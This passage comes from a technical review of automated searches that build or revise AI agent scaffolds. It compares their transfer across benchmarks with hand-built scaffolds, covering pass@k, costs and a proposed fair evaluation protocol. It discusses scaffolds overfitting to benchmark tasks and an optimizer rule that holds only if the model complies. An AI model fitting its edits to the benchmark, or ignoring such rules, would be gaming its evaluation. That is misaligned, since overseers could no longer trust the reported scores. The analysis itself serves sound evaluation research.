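The amount of search also varied widely among the rival methods, which Xia and colleagues adapted to this setting. Their version of Meta-Harness evaluated a single candidate, while Lee and colleagues typically evaluate about 60, so the 69.0% is weak evidence about Meta-Harness as a method. RRSI tried four candidates on ten tasks each. None passed its acceptance rule, so RRSI would have kept the seed, but Xia and colleagues tested the candidate with the best search score. Self-Harness had the largest budget and gained only 0.3 points, so more search doesn't guarantee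 transfer.

Results from other combinations are more convincing. TransHarness built interventions for three base models, each in a plain scaffold and in its vendor's scaffold, and tested them on both benchmarks. All 12 scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points, which random variation between rollouts would rarely produce. The average gain was 4.1 points on DeepSWE and 3.0 on Terminal-Bench. The paper describes all scores as averages of three runs, but these Terminal-Bench scores all correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 89, so they may come from single runs, and the individual gains are uncertain. The best result, 95.5% against 89.9%, is a difference of five tasks.

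Whether advice transfers to another benchmark depends on how often it takes effect there and how much it changes the success rate when it does. The overall gain is the product of the two. An intervention that takes effect in 40% of runs and raises the success rate in those runs by 10 points gains 4 points overall. On another benchmark, it might take effect in only 10% of runs and gain 1 point. It might also take effect just as often but give advice that is wrong for that benchmark, and lower the score.

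Xia and colleagues varied the timing and content of the guidance separately on DeepSWE. Showing the same guidance at the first opportunity, without the learned triggers, scored 72.6%, 3.8 points below the full version, a gap that could be chance. Keeping the triggers but prescribing a fixed correction scored 65.5%, with about 30 recoveries and 56 regressions. This is well below the seed, and the drop is too large to be noise alone. Guidance on what to inspect seems to transfer better than guidance on what to change.

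Scaffolds built from fewer search tasks did worse on DeepSWE. With 25 and 50 tasks, they scored 3.2 and 2.4 points below the seed, and with 75 tasks, 1.2 points above it. The three smaller searches also used a different procedure from the main one, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole difference.

### Where the gains carried over

Three other search systems have been through similar tests. In this table, the last column is the score of a scaffold that the same system searched for on the test benchmark itself or on similar tasks:

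| System | Search → test | Best seed | Transferred | Searched for this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Maths → reading comprehension | 65.8 | 70.9 | 79.4 |
| Meta Agent Search | Maths → mixed exam | 65.9 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench → Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot → SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | 50.0 |
| ModularRSI | Terminal tasks → SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
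| ModularRSI | Software tasks → Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 52.4 |

For Meta Agent Search, the transferred score is the average of the three best agents from the maths search. Hu and colleagues emphasize a larger lead, 25.9 points over the best hand-written design on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the search used MGSM, which is GSM8K problems translated into other languages, so this is close to a test on the same benchmark. The lead was 13.2 points on GSM-Hard, which is GSM8K with larger numbers. The reading test is much less similar to MGSM, and there the agents kept a lead of about 5 points. On the mixed exam, only one of the three beat the best hand-written design, by 1.1 points with a margin of error of about 3 points. All these agents used GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gains would be with current models.

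The Darwin Gödel Machine transferred well in only one direction. The agent found by searching on SWE-bench achieved 89% of the gain on Polyglot that a search on Polyglot achieved, even though the base model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini. In the other direction, the figure was 15%, and the gain of 4.5 points amounts to nine tasks out of 200, which could be luck. Differences between the benchmarks' tasks may explain the asymmetry. According to *Darwin Godel Machine*, a Polyglot task mostly involves writing one file from scratch, while SWE-bench tasks can require edits to several. A search on SWE-bench is therefore more likely to produce good tools for finding and editing code, which are also useful on Polyglot.

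The same paper also restricted a search to Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one from a search on all the languages. This is some evidence that tools written during a Python-only search transfer to other languages, at least for short exercises.

*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) kept all benchmark tasks out of the search. Annotators built 2,000 new tasks from material on GitHub, Kaggle and other sites, using the benchmarks only to decide which categories to cover. The search used either 120 terminal tasks or 120 software tasks. It started from Terminus 2 and revised five parts of the scaffold separately: the main loop, the tools, the handling of terminal output, the conversation history, and the decision to stop. For each part, the optimizer compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and prioritized changes supported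 by evidence from many tasks. A final round combined the five parts and removed conflicts.

All of ModularRSI's gains are on benchmarks whose tasks the search never used, since even its terminal tasks come from outside Terminal-Bench. The gain on Terminal-Bench was 4.9 points after a search on terminal tasks and 1.9 points after a search on software tasks. The 1.9-point gain is only five more successes in 267 attempts, which is well within the noise. The 2.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified after a search on terminal tasks is more reliable because that benchmark has 500 tasks.

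Wu and colleagues also gave Meta-Harness and the system of Lin and colleagues the same seed, terminal tasks and search budget. Meta-Harness improved on the seed by 1.9 points and the other system by 2.2, whereas Meta-Harness lost 4.1 points in Xia and colleagues' test. The two results don't clearly contradict each other, since either could be due to chance and the second search was far shorter. In each paper, the new system came first in a comparison that its own developers ran.

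### Nine datasets, and more than one attempt

Meta-Harness found a text-classification scaffold using three datasets, and Lee and colleagues then tested it on nine others. They kept the code fixed but gave the scaffold labelled examples from each new dataset. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the hand-built ACE, a lead of 2.9 points, down from 7.7 on the original three datasets. The scaffold was about 12 points ahead on scientific citations and Amazon reviews and 9 points ahead on hateful tweets, but on the other six datasets it was slightly behind on average.

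Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, repeated this kind of search with a smaller base model, GPT-OSS-20B, and made 64 attempts at each test question. From n attempts with c successes, they estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all questions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A question solved once in 64 attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1 but counts fully towards pass@64.

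They then transferred the scaffold to three new datasets. At pass@1 it was slightly ahead of the seed, a prompt with labelled examples, on two of them. With two attempts it had already fallen behind on both, and the gap grew from there:

| Dataset | pass@4: seed → transferred | pass@8: seed → transferred | Change at pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER (financial terms) | 79.1 → 76.4 | 82.4 → 79.2 | −6.0 |
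| GoEmotions (emotions in comments) | 56.7 → 52.8 | 61.1 → 55.9 | −8.0 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' queries) | 89.7 → 79.3 | 91.1 → 80.1 | −11.3 |

On the datasets used for the search, pass@64 had risen on two out of three.

Part of the loss may come from less variety between attempts. The seed draws new examples for every attempt, so its 64 prompts differ and sometimes lead to the right answer by a different route. A scaffold that answers more consistently loses this advantage. This matters when there is a way to pick out the correct attempt, such as running tests on a patch, but not for someone who needs only one answer per question.

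Kim and colleagues found a more specific fault on Banking77. The scaffold chooses its prompt by the number and length of the labels. If there are at least 30 short labels, it uses a prompt that allows several answers separated by semicolons. This suits LawBench, one of the search datasets, where a defendant can face several charges. Banking77 also has many short labels, but only one is correct for each query. For example, when a customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States, the agent answered with both "order_physical_card" and "country_support", and the grader accepted only the second.

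Held-out LawBench cases could not have revealed this fault, because they also allow several answers. Lee and colleagues' scaffold, which came from a separate search with a larger base model, shows a similar pattern. It scored 5.0 points higher than a 32-example prompt on FiNER and 2.7 points higher on GoEmotions, but 3.3 points lower on Banking77.

Revising a scaffold can also lower its score on a single attempt but raise it when several attempts are allowed. When Wu and colleagues let their optimizer revise the whole scaffold at once, pass@1 on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.6% to 46.4%, while pass@3 rose from 58.4% to 64.0%.

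### Hand-built scaffolds on other benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al.) compares its own generalist scaffold, which has the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark, with scaffolds made for one kind of task. CORE-Agent, whose prompts are about reproducing research, beat the generalist in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench. SWE-agent, which has its own commands for editing code, beat it in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work per task.

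This shows that specialized scaffolds tend to win on the tasks they were made for, but nobody ran CORE-Agent on SWE-bench or SWE-agent on CORE-Bench to see how they do elsewhere. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes Exgentic, a study closer to a transfer test. It ran five agent designs with five base models on six benchmarks, without adapting the agents to each benchmark.

Xia and colleagues' results contain another comparison, which they don't discuss. Before any search, they ran three vendors' hand-built scaffolds and a plain scaffold with the same base models:

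| Base model and vendor's scaffold | Lead over Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Lead over mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in Qwen Code | +1.1 | −9.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash in ZCode | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DeepSeek Harness | +5.6 | −2.4 |

All three vendors' scaffolds score higher than the plain scaffold they are compared with on Terminal-Bench, the older and heavily contested benchmark, and lower on DeepSWE, the newer one. Tuning to Terminal-Bench would produce this pattern, but so would a difference between the two plain scaffolds. Terminus 2, used on Terminal-Bench, is slow and loses points to time limits, while mini-SWE-agent, used on DeepSWE, was designed for the kind of code repository tasks that DeepSWE contains. A fair test would run the same plain scaffold on both benchmarks.

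### When failed transfer is acceptable

A scaffold that fails on a second benchmark isn't necessarily overfitted. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that how general an agent should be depends on its purpose. A court that uses the LawBench scaffold to sort criminal cases doesn't need it to classify bank customers' queries. CORE-Agent's instructions for reproducing papers can help a research group even though they would probably be useless for fixing Django. The failure matters if the developers present the scaffold as a better way to run agents in general.

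The most informative second benchmark for separating useful specialization from overfitting has the same kind of work but a different source and format. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can't fully separate the two, and neither can a very different benchmark, since a usefully specialized scaffold and an overfitted one may both fail there. For the LawBench scaffold, a suitable test would use criminal cases from another collection, with a different answer format. If the gain disappeared there, the scaffold would contain mostly LawBench's conventions and little knowledge of criminal charges.

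## Comparing discovered and hand-built scaffolds on equal terms

Most of the tests so far compare a discovered scaffold with the seed its search started from. But a company choosing between an automated search and a team of engineers needs to know which finished scaffold is better and what each one cost. Published comparisons of discovered and hand-built scaffolds are rarely made on equal terms, and the advantage doesn't always go to the same side.

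| What differs | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Only one side tuned its scaffold on the test tasks | The side that tuned |
| The hand-built baseline is weak or outdated | The discovered scaffold |
| The base models or their reasoning settings differ | The side with the stronger model or higher setting |
| One side gets more time or more attempts per task | The side that gets more |
| Nobody counts the engineers' hours | The hand-built scaffold, which looks too cheap |
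| Nobody counts earlier search runs | The discovered scaffold, which looks too cheap and whose score hides some of the selection |

These effects can be larger than the leads that papers report. Terminal-Bench (2026) attributes 12.1 points of Claude Code's gain with Opus 4.6 between versions 2.0 and 2.1 to repaired tasks. Anyone who compares a new scaffold's score on 2.1 with Claude Code's old score on 2.0 credits the new scaffold with those points.

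### Five attempts with one scaffold, or one attempt with a better one

An optimizer that tests every candidate on the benchmark attempts each task many times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* examines whether the agent would do better by using those attempts to solve the tasks directly. It compares four methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1. All start from the same seed scaffold, which gives the model a single shell tool, and all get five attempts per task.

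- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the seed scaffold and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement gives the agent a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- Harness evolution revises one scaffold for all tasks after each round. It uses the search system of Lin and colleagues without the web research.
- Harness scaling revises a separate scaffold for each task.

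In one condition, nobody sees test results during the process. In parallel sampling, the model then judges for itself which of its attempts looks best. In the other condition, the methods can use the benchmark's tests after every attempt. These are the averages over three base models:

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
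| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling beats harness evolution by 4.9 points. Under the earlier coin-flip assumptions, luck in the rollouts gives this difference a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. But much of the lead comes from GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3% with the seed scaffold to 69.7% with the revised one. The leads for the other two models are 3.3 and 1.6 points.

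With tests, the lead grows to 12.3 points, but most of that comes from how the two methods use the tests. Parallel sampling submits an attempt that has already passed, if there is one. If an agent solves a task half the time, making five attempts and using a test to pick one raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. This improvement comes from using the grader to choose which attempt to submit, not from a more capable agent, and a developer with a new bug usually has no such grader.

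This is why parallel sampling has the same score in both columns. Its 82.0 is a pass@5 score, while harness evolution's 69.7 comes from single attempts with the chosen scaffold. If we count every task harness evolution solved in any of its five rounds, it reaches 79.0, and parallel sampling's lead shrinks to 3 points.

The paper's better argument against harness evolution compares single attempts, so it doesn't depend on parallel sampling. A better scaffold should succeed more often on a single attempt, but the scaffold found by the search improved on the seed's success rate by only 2.1 points.

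The budgets are equal only if the user has no tasks beyond these 89. A search runs once, whereas parallel sampling needs five attempts on every future task. For a user with thousands of tasks, the comparison would therefore understate the value of a scaffold that was really better. The advantage of searching only once is theoretical here, since the same paper found no gain on held-out tasks. Doubling the budget to ten attempts for Opus 4.6 didn't help either. Without tests, harness evolution reached 71.9% and parallel sampling 73.6%.

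None of the four methods involves a hand-built scaffold, but engineers can benefit from extra attempts in the same way. Warp's agent and Agentless both write several patches and submit one. Discovered and hand-built scaffolds should therefore be compared using the same number of attempts and, if there are several, the same way of choosing which one to submit.

### When adapting to the task is the goal

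The same paper found the opposite on ARC-AGI-3. There, the agent revises its scaffold while it plays, using the feedback the game gives any player. The revisions only have to help with the current game, so fitting the scaffold to that game is part of the task.

The starting point was VISTA, a hand-built scaffold that lets the model inspect images of the game, with its memory functions switched off. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The scores are averages over the 25 public games:

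| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent can revise its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent can also write tools, instructions and event-triggered rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The last version beat VISTA without memory on 19 games and lost on 4 with Opus 4.8, and won on 18 and lost on 6 with Terra, so the gain doesn't depend on a few lucky games.

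In the game tr87, Terra had trouble comparing the small symbols by eye. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its memory. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compares symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions.

The comparison is equal in game actions but not necessarily in computation. Opus 4.8 performed an average of 169 operations per game on its own scaffold, mostly running tools it had written, and these don't count towards the 2,000 game actions. The paper also tested five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, with a limit of 12 hours of real time, which included time spent on revisions. The gains there were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. But the games and starting scaffolds were also different, so the time limit may not explain the smaller gains.

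### Tycho's 100 and the self-built scaffolds' 40

The largest published gap between hand-built and discovered scaffolds is also on ARC-AGI-3. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) presents a scaffold that lets the model write a program imitating the game it is playing, test the program against what it has observed, and use it to choose actions. The model can also decide that building or using such a program isn't worthwhile. People steered Tycho's development, though AI may have written some of the code.

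Two of Tycho's three developers also ran the study in which models built and revised their own scaffolds. Lehmann and Vahdati report that, with Claude Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, Tycho scores 100 on every public game, while the self-built scaffolds average 39.95 on 20 of these games after two revisions. Several differences between the projects could contribute to this 60-point gap.

Tycho's developers had more access to the test games. Both projects named the same five games for development, but Tycho's developers chose among four policies by their results on all 25, so the other 20 were held out only for the self-built scaffolds. This favours Tycho, though luck in choosing the policy can have had very little effect. The best of four equally good policies would score about one standard deviation too high, or roughly 4 points given the noise Lehmann and Vahdati measured. The selection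 runs also used Opus 4.8, so lucky rollouts couldn't carry over to the final runs with Opus 5. The effect could be larger if the developers also used the 20 games to design the policies, but there is no way to tell from the scores how large.

The two kinds of scaffold also use the model very differently. Tycho keeps the complete record of play available and calls Opus 5 about 600 times per game. The self-built scaffolds call it about 18 times and mainly run code that it wrote before the game began. The two projects count calls differently, so only the rough size of the gap is reliable.

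Tycho's advantage may be fair, since deciding when to call the model is part of designing a scaffold, and its developers may have made a better choice. However, the models in the other study had instructions to use inference economically, which probably discouraged designs with hundreds of calls. Their 39.95 may therefore be lower than the score they could have reached if asked only to maximize it.

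Spending more per game isn't enough by itself to get a high score. Retrodict, another human-steered scaffold, scores 99.86 with GPT-5.6 Sol at about $26 per game. The first versions of two of the scaffolds that Sol built for itself cost $31 and $38 per game and scored about 44. But Retrodict used a higher reasoning setting, and its developer had tried earlier versions on all the public games.

Lehmann and Vahdati also cite two projects that hold the models fixed. In one, a scaffold called Schema scored 98.98 and Claude Code scored 42.83. In the other, Twin scored 93.3 and Codex scored 61.1, though Twin used more computation. These results confirm that a scaffold designed for the games helps a great deal, but people built both scaffolds in each comparison.

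All of these scores come from public games. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, Rodionov (2026) reached about 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol, using fewer than half the actions of the human baseline. He warns that this shows only that the public set is saturated, because the model is newer than the games and nobody has tested the scaffold on held-out ones. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize has released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games, which developers can study and which may end up in training data. If Opus 5 had seen such material, both Tycho and the self-built scaffolds could benefit, but a scaffold that calls the model 600 times has more opportunities to draw on memorized material. Testing on the private games would avoid this problem.

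The gap also depends on the base model. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.6 to 97.6 in the scaffolds it built for itself, and 99.9 on the official leaderboard in a simple scaffold that preserves its reasoning between steps. A better scaffold can add little to a model this good on these games.

### Stock scaffolds on the same held-out tasks

HarnessOpt-Bench, in which language models improve weak seed scaffolds, has a better-controlled comparison. Ursekar and colleagues also ran five existing hand-built scaffolds on the same test tasks with the same base models: OpenCode, goose, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2. The scores for the discovered scaffolds in this table follow from the normalized gains of the ten combinations of model and coding agent:

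| Benchmark | Seed | Discovered, average | Discovered, best | Hand-built, average | Hand-built, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 62% | 76% | 67% | 73% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 55% | 72% | 57% | 70% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 34% | 46% | 43% | 61% (OpenCode) |
| GAIA | 0% | 33% | 49% | 31% | 51% (OpenHands) |

On three of the benchmarks, the best discovered scaffolds are within about 2 points of the best hand-built one. On Terminal-Bench they are 15 points behind. Comparing averages is fairer, because the best of ten results benefits more from luck than the best of five. The hand-built scaffolds have higher averages on three benchmarks, by 2 to 9 points.

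The result depends heavily on which hand-built scaffold is used for comparison. On OfficeQA, the best discovered scaffold scores 25 points above goose but only 2 above mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode comes first on Terminal-Bench and last on BrowseComp-Plus, where it does slightly worse than the seed. A paper with only one hand-built baseline could truthfully report a large win, a tie or a clear loss.

The two sides also had unequal chances to tune. The optimizers used other tasks from each benchmark and the same base model as in the test, while the stock scaffolds ran without any adaptation, which favours the discovered scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench there may also be a bias the other way, because all 89 tasks are public and the developers of OpenCode and the other stock scaffolds could have tuned on the 36 test tasks. That might explain part of OpenCode's lead on this benchmark, but nobody has measured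 the effect.

A search can also start from a mature scaffold, as Xia and colleagues did with TransHarness. It raised scores by an average of 4.0 points in the vendors' own scaffolds and 3.1 points in plain ones, so starting from a mature scaffold did not reduce the gain.

The headline comparison reported for TransHarness is less equal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.6 points above GPT-6 Astra, but it ran in its vendor's scaffold with TransHarness on top, while Astra ran in plain Terminus 2. Before any search, the DeepSeek model had already scored 89.9% in its vendor's scaffold, matching Astra's score in Terminus 2.

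### SelfSearch's tie with Codex

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) uses no benchmark tasks in its search. An agent receives a copy of its own code and records of how earlier versions edited themselves. It looks for problems in those records, such as a search tool that cut off the text it was supposed to find, and revises its code to avoid them. The revised agent then makes the next revision. Two lines of agents each went through ten rounds and could read each other's records.

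One of the resulting scaffolds solved 73 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yang and colleagues used the same settings as a public comparison of nine scaffolds with this model, in which Codex came first, also with 73 tasks. Both scaffolds solved the same 66 tasks, and each solved 7 that the other failed. With one attempt per task, a 95% interval for the true difference would extend about 8 percentage points either way, so either scaffold could be clearly better.

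The remaining biases could have raised or lowered Codex's score. Codex had the highest of nine scores, so its result probably includes some luck, and its developers could have tuned it on these tasks. But OpenAI built Codex for its own models, and here it ran on one from DeepSeek.

Changing the settings raised the score about as much as the search did. In the main experiment, which used medium reasoning effort and tighter limits, the search raised the score from 65.2% to 73.0%, a gain of 7.8 points. With the same model, the final scaffold scored 82.0% at the higher effort and wider limits of the public comparison, a further gain of 9 points from the settings alone. Yang and colleagues don't report the initial agent's score at the higher settings, so it isn't clear how much the search contributed to the tie.

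The search cost $4.03, excluding the pilot searches Yang and colleagues used to refine the prompts, their working time and the final evaluation. They also ran two searches that tested every revision on ten SWE-bench tasks. These cost $7.90 and $8.59 with the same models and did about as well on other tasks. The budgets weren't matched, but the comparison suggests that testing accounted for much of the cost even with only ten tasks.

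### When a search pays for itself

A search has a fixed cost, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often people use the result. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compare the total cost per correct answer. Suppose a search costs C and finds a scaffold that answers a share a of questions correctly at a cost of c each. The hand-built scaffold has the corresponding values a₀ and c₀. After n questions, the discovered scaffold is cheaper per correct answer if

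(C + n·c) / (n·a) < c₀ / a₀

which means that n must exceed C / (c₀·a/a₀ − c). If the term in brackets is zero or negative, the search never pays off.

In an invented example, a hand-built scaffold answers 65% of questions correctly at 1 cent per question, and a discovered one answers 70% correctly at 1.05 cents. The discovered scaffold could cost up to 1.077 cents per question and still match the hand-built one's cost per correct answer, so by that measure it saves 0.027 cents per question. A $4 search would take about 15,000 questions to pay for itself, and it never would if the discovered scaffold cost 1.1 cents per question.

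El and colleagues repeated the search method of Hu and colleagues on four sets of questions. On two of them, the discovered agents broke even after about 15,000 questions. On the other two, they never did, because they cost more to run and their accuracy didn't improve enough to make up for it. The agents used GPT-3.5, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current prices. The comparison also treats correct answers at the same price as equally good, but a hospital might pay more per correct answer to get fewer wrong ones.

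They also varied which earlier designs they gave the optimizer. When they gave it all its previous designs, as in the original method, the chosen agent averaged 52.2% on test questions. When they gave it only the initial hand-written designs each time, the average was 55.9%. The best hand-written design reached 49.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making many independent designs and keeping the best, as parallel sampling does with attempts at a task. The ranking is uncertain because they ran only three searches per condition.

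For agents, most of the money can go into evaluation. Writing and revising the code cost about $50 of inference for each of Lehmann and Vahdati's 27 lineages. Playing the games cost $16,130 of the study's $18,129 total, although much of that went to measuring the results rather than to the search. None of these figures includes human labour. Labour may well be the largest cost of a hand-built scaffold, so counting only inference will make engineering look almost free.

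### A fair protocol

Organizers could remove most of these inequalities with five rules:

1. Both scaffolds use the same base model, reasoning setting, time limit and number of attempts per task. If a scaffold may choose among several attempts, the other may do so in the same way, and neither sees the tests when choosing.
2. Both sides work with the same visible tasks and get the same traces and test results. Ideally, these tasks are new to everyone, since engineers can't forget a benchmark they have tuned on for a year. If engineers may read about other teams' methods online, so may the optimizer.
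3. Both sides log every evaluation, including abandoned versions and pilot searches, along with their working hours and inference costs.
4. Both sides submit their code by a deadline, and nobody changes it afterwards.
5. The organizers run both scaffolds on unseen tasks from the same domain, with several rollouts per task. They do this once and publish the result whatever it is.

The following numbers are invented. An automated search and a team of engineers both start from the same plain scaffold and work with 90 visible tasks. The organizers then test the plain scaffold and the two resulting scaffolds on 600 unseen tasks, with five rollouts per task. An attempt costs $1, and an hour of human work costs $100.

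| | Plain | Discovered | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on visible tasks | 60% | 78% | 74% |
| Score on unseen tasks | 56% | 61% | 66% |
| Gain on visible tasks | | 18 | 14 |
| Gain on unseen tasks | | 5 | 10 |
| Adaptation gap | | 13 | 4 |
| Attempts during development | | 5,400 | 1,350 |
| Hours of work | | 40 | 300 |
| Development cost | | $9,400 | $31,350 |

The discovered scaffold would lead a public leaderboard based on the visible tasks by 4 points, but the hand-built one leads by 5 on unseen tasks. Both improved on the plain scaffold, but less than a third of the discovered scaffold's gain carried over to the unseen tasks.

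The 95% interval for the 5-point lead runs from about 2 to 8 points, using the variances from the earlier sample-size calculation. With only 90 unseen tasks, it would run from about −3 to 13, and the organizers couldn't tell which scaffold was better.

The engineers also spent more than three times as much. Suppose the organizers had set a limit of $10,000, and the engineers' version at that point would have scored 60% on the unseen tasks. The two scaffolds would be practically tied. We also don't know what the search would have found with $31,350. It would be better to set two or three budgets in advance, freeze each side's scaffold at every budget, and test all the frozen versions at the end.

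Even a perfectly fair test of this kind compares only two scaffolds, so it can't establish which method is better. On ARC-AGI-3, the same procedure with the same model produced one lineage that gained 33 points on held-out games and another that lost 15. Showing that searches build better scaffolds than engineers do, or the reverse, would take several independent searches and several teams. With five searches and five teams at these invented prices, development alone would cost about $204,000, and the engineers would account for three quarters of it. The expense may be one reason researchers usually compare their search with an existing hand-built scaffold.

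## Search rules that limit overfitting

A fair comparison can reveal overfitting only after the search is finished, but developers can also build rules into the search that make overfitting less likely. These rules apply at four points, and each will probably block some useful edits along with the benchmark-specific ones.

| Point in the search | Typical rule | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer sees | Traces from only some tasks, scores without traces, or no benchmark results at all | Faults that appear only on hidden tasks stay unrepaired |
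| What it may change | No task names or task-specific values, and few edits at a time | Slower progress, and no shortcuts that would help on similar tasks |
| When a candidate replaces the current scaffold | Its lead must exceed the noise, justify its running cost, or leave other results intact | Small real improvements fail the test |
| Which version people finally use | The best version on validation tasks, not the latest | Those tasks can't guide the edits |

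Ursekar and colleagues' graded disclosure is a rule of the first kind. Keeping the version with the best development score, which Lehmann and Vahdati tried retrospectively, is a rule of the last kind.

### Only edits that make sense on any task

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) restrict what the optimizer may write. Every edit in their system, HarnessCompass, must pass a "generalization gate". An edit may contain a rule and the conditions under which it applies, but it may not mention a particular task, test or private function, and code may not branch on words that occur only in certain tasks. For example, a rule about when to repair a shared function and when to repair only the place that calls it could help in any repository, while an instruction to extend one format's code to handle another solves a single task.

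The gate also controls where an edit goes. Advice must go in the prompt or memory, and code must perform an action, such as running a test or installing a missing package. The rule exists because code that only shows advice depends on rough signs, such as recent commands, to determine when the advice applies. TransHarness, by contrast, uses triggers of this kind.

The gate is a passage in the optimizer's own instructions, and no separate check enforces it, so it works only if the optimizer complies. HarnessCompass also has the agent report what made the scaffold hard to use after each failed task, once before and once after it learns the result. The system keeps only complaints that the trace supports. Each round also produces two candidates, one with changes to code and one with changes to advice, and the system merges useful edits from the weaker candidate into the stronger one.

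The search used 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the other 450 served as the held-out test set. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning switched off, was both the base model and the optimizer. The comparison was with Agentic Harness Engineering, the system of Lin and colleagues, starting from the same seed with a single shell tool:

| Scaffold | Rounds | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Adaptation gap |
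|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% | |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% | 5.9 |
| HarnessCompass, gate only | 2 | 62.0% | 58.4% | 1.2 |
| Gate and agent feedback | 12 | 66.0% | 55.8% | 7.8 |
| Full HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% | 3.2 |

HarnessCompass kept almost three quarters of its gain on the held-out tasks, compared with about a third for the other system. It led by 5.7 points on those tasks, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 points, assuming the variances from the earlier sample-size calculation and one attempt per task. The difference in speed is smaller than it looks, because each HarnessCompass round runs three scaffolds on all 50 tasks.

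HarnessCompass also scored higher on the search tasks, so the gate had no visible downside in this test. But the ablation compares the gate with an untouched seed, not with the same search without a gate, so the gate's own contribution is unclear. Adding the agent's feedback raised the search score by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6, with the gate still in force. That drop could be chance, but if it isn't, edits can satisfy the gate and still fit the search tasks. The held-out tasks also come from the same 12 Python repositories, so they can't show whether the rules are as general as the gate is meant to require.

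Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then ran the frozen scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's held-out score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, less than half the gain with GPT-5.4, and the interval for a gain of that size includes zero. On the 50 search tasks, Sonnet gained 8 points, although the search had not used it. The extra gain is only two or three tasks, but it may mean that some of the scaffold's fit to the search tasks carries over to another model.

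### Fewer edits and stricter acceptance

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, limit both what the optimizer proposes and what the search accepts. If a candidate bundles several edits and scores higher, nobody knows which edit helped, and useless ones get in along with it. RRSI therefore caps the number of edits per candidate in round t of T at

b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

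converted to a whole number. The cap falls from 3 or 4 edits at the start to 1 at the end. A log of every edit and its measured effect keeps the optimizer from retesting failed ideas. When scores have stalled for three rounds, the search reserves one of the two candidates per round for a part of the scaffold it hasn't tried changing. Parts that have brought no gain over the last four or five rounds are marked for deletion.

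Before any evaluation, a language model reads the changed code and rejects task names, task-specific values and answers. A candidate then needs a score of at least

S(candidate) ≥ S(best so far) − δ

where δ is how far apart repeated runs of the unchanged seed landed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, that was 3 of 178 attempts, or 1.7 points. This floor stops the scaffold from getting steadily worse through losses that are each small enough to pass for noise.

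Under the next rule, a candidate that leads the current scaffold by more than δ may use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional attempt it solves. An early candidate that solved seven more attempts was allowed up to 185% more tokens and was accepted with 130% more. If the lead is δ or less, a higher score isn't enough on Terminal-Bench, and the candidate has to save tokens or introduce a new kind of component.

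This value of δ may be too low. Under the earlier coin-flip assumptions, an edit with no effect would pass it about a quarter of the time. In the first round, two candidates each added a check before finishing and advice on long-running commands. One solved seven more attempts than the seed and was accepted. The other solved three more than the seed, used 26% more tokens and was rejected. A difference of four attempts between such similar candidates could easily be luck.

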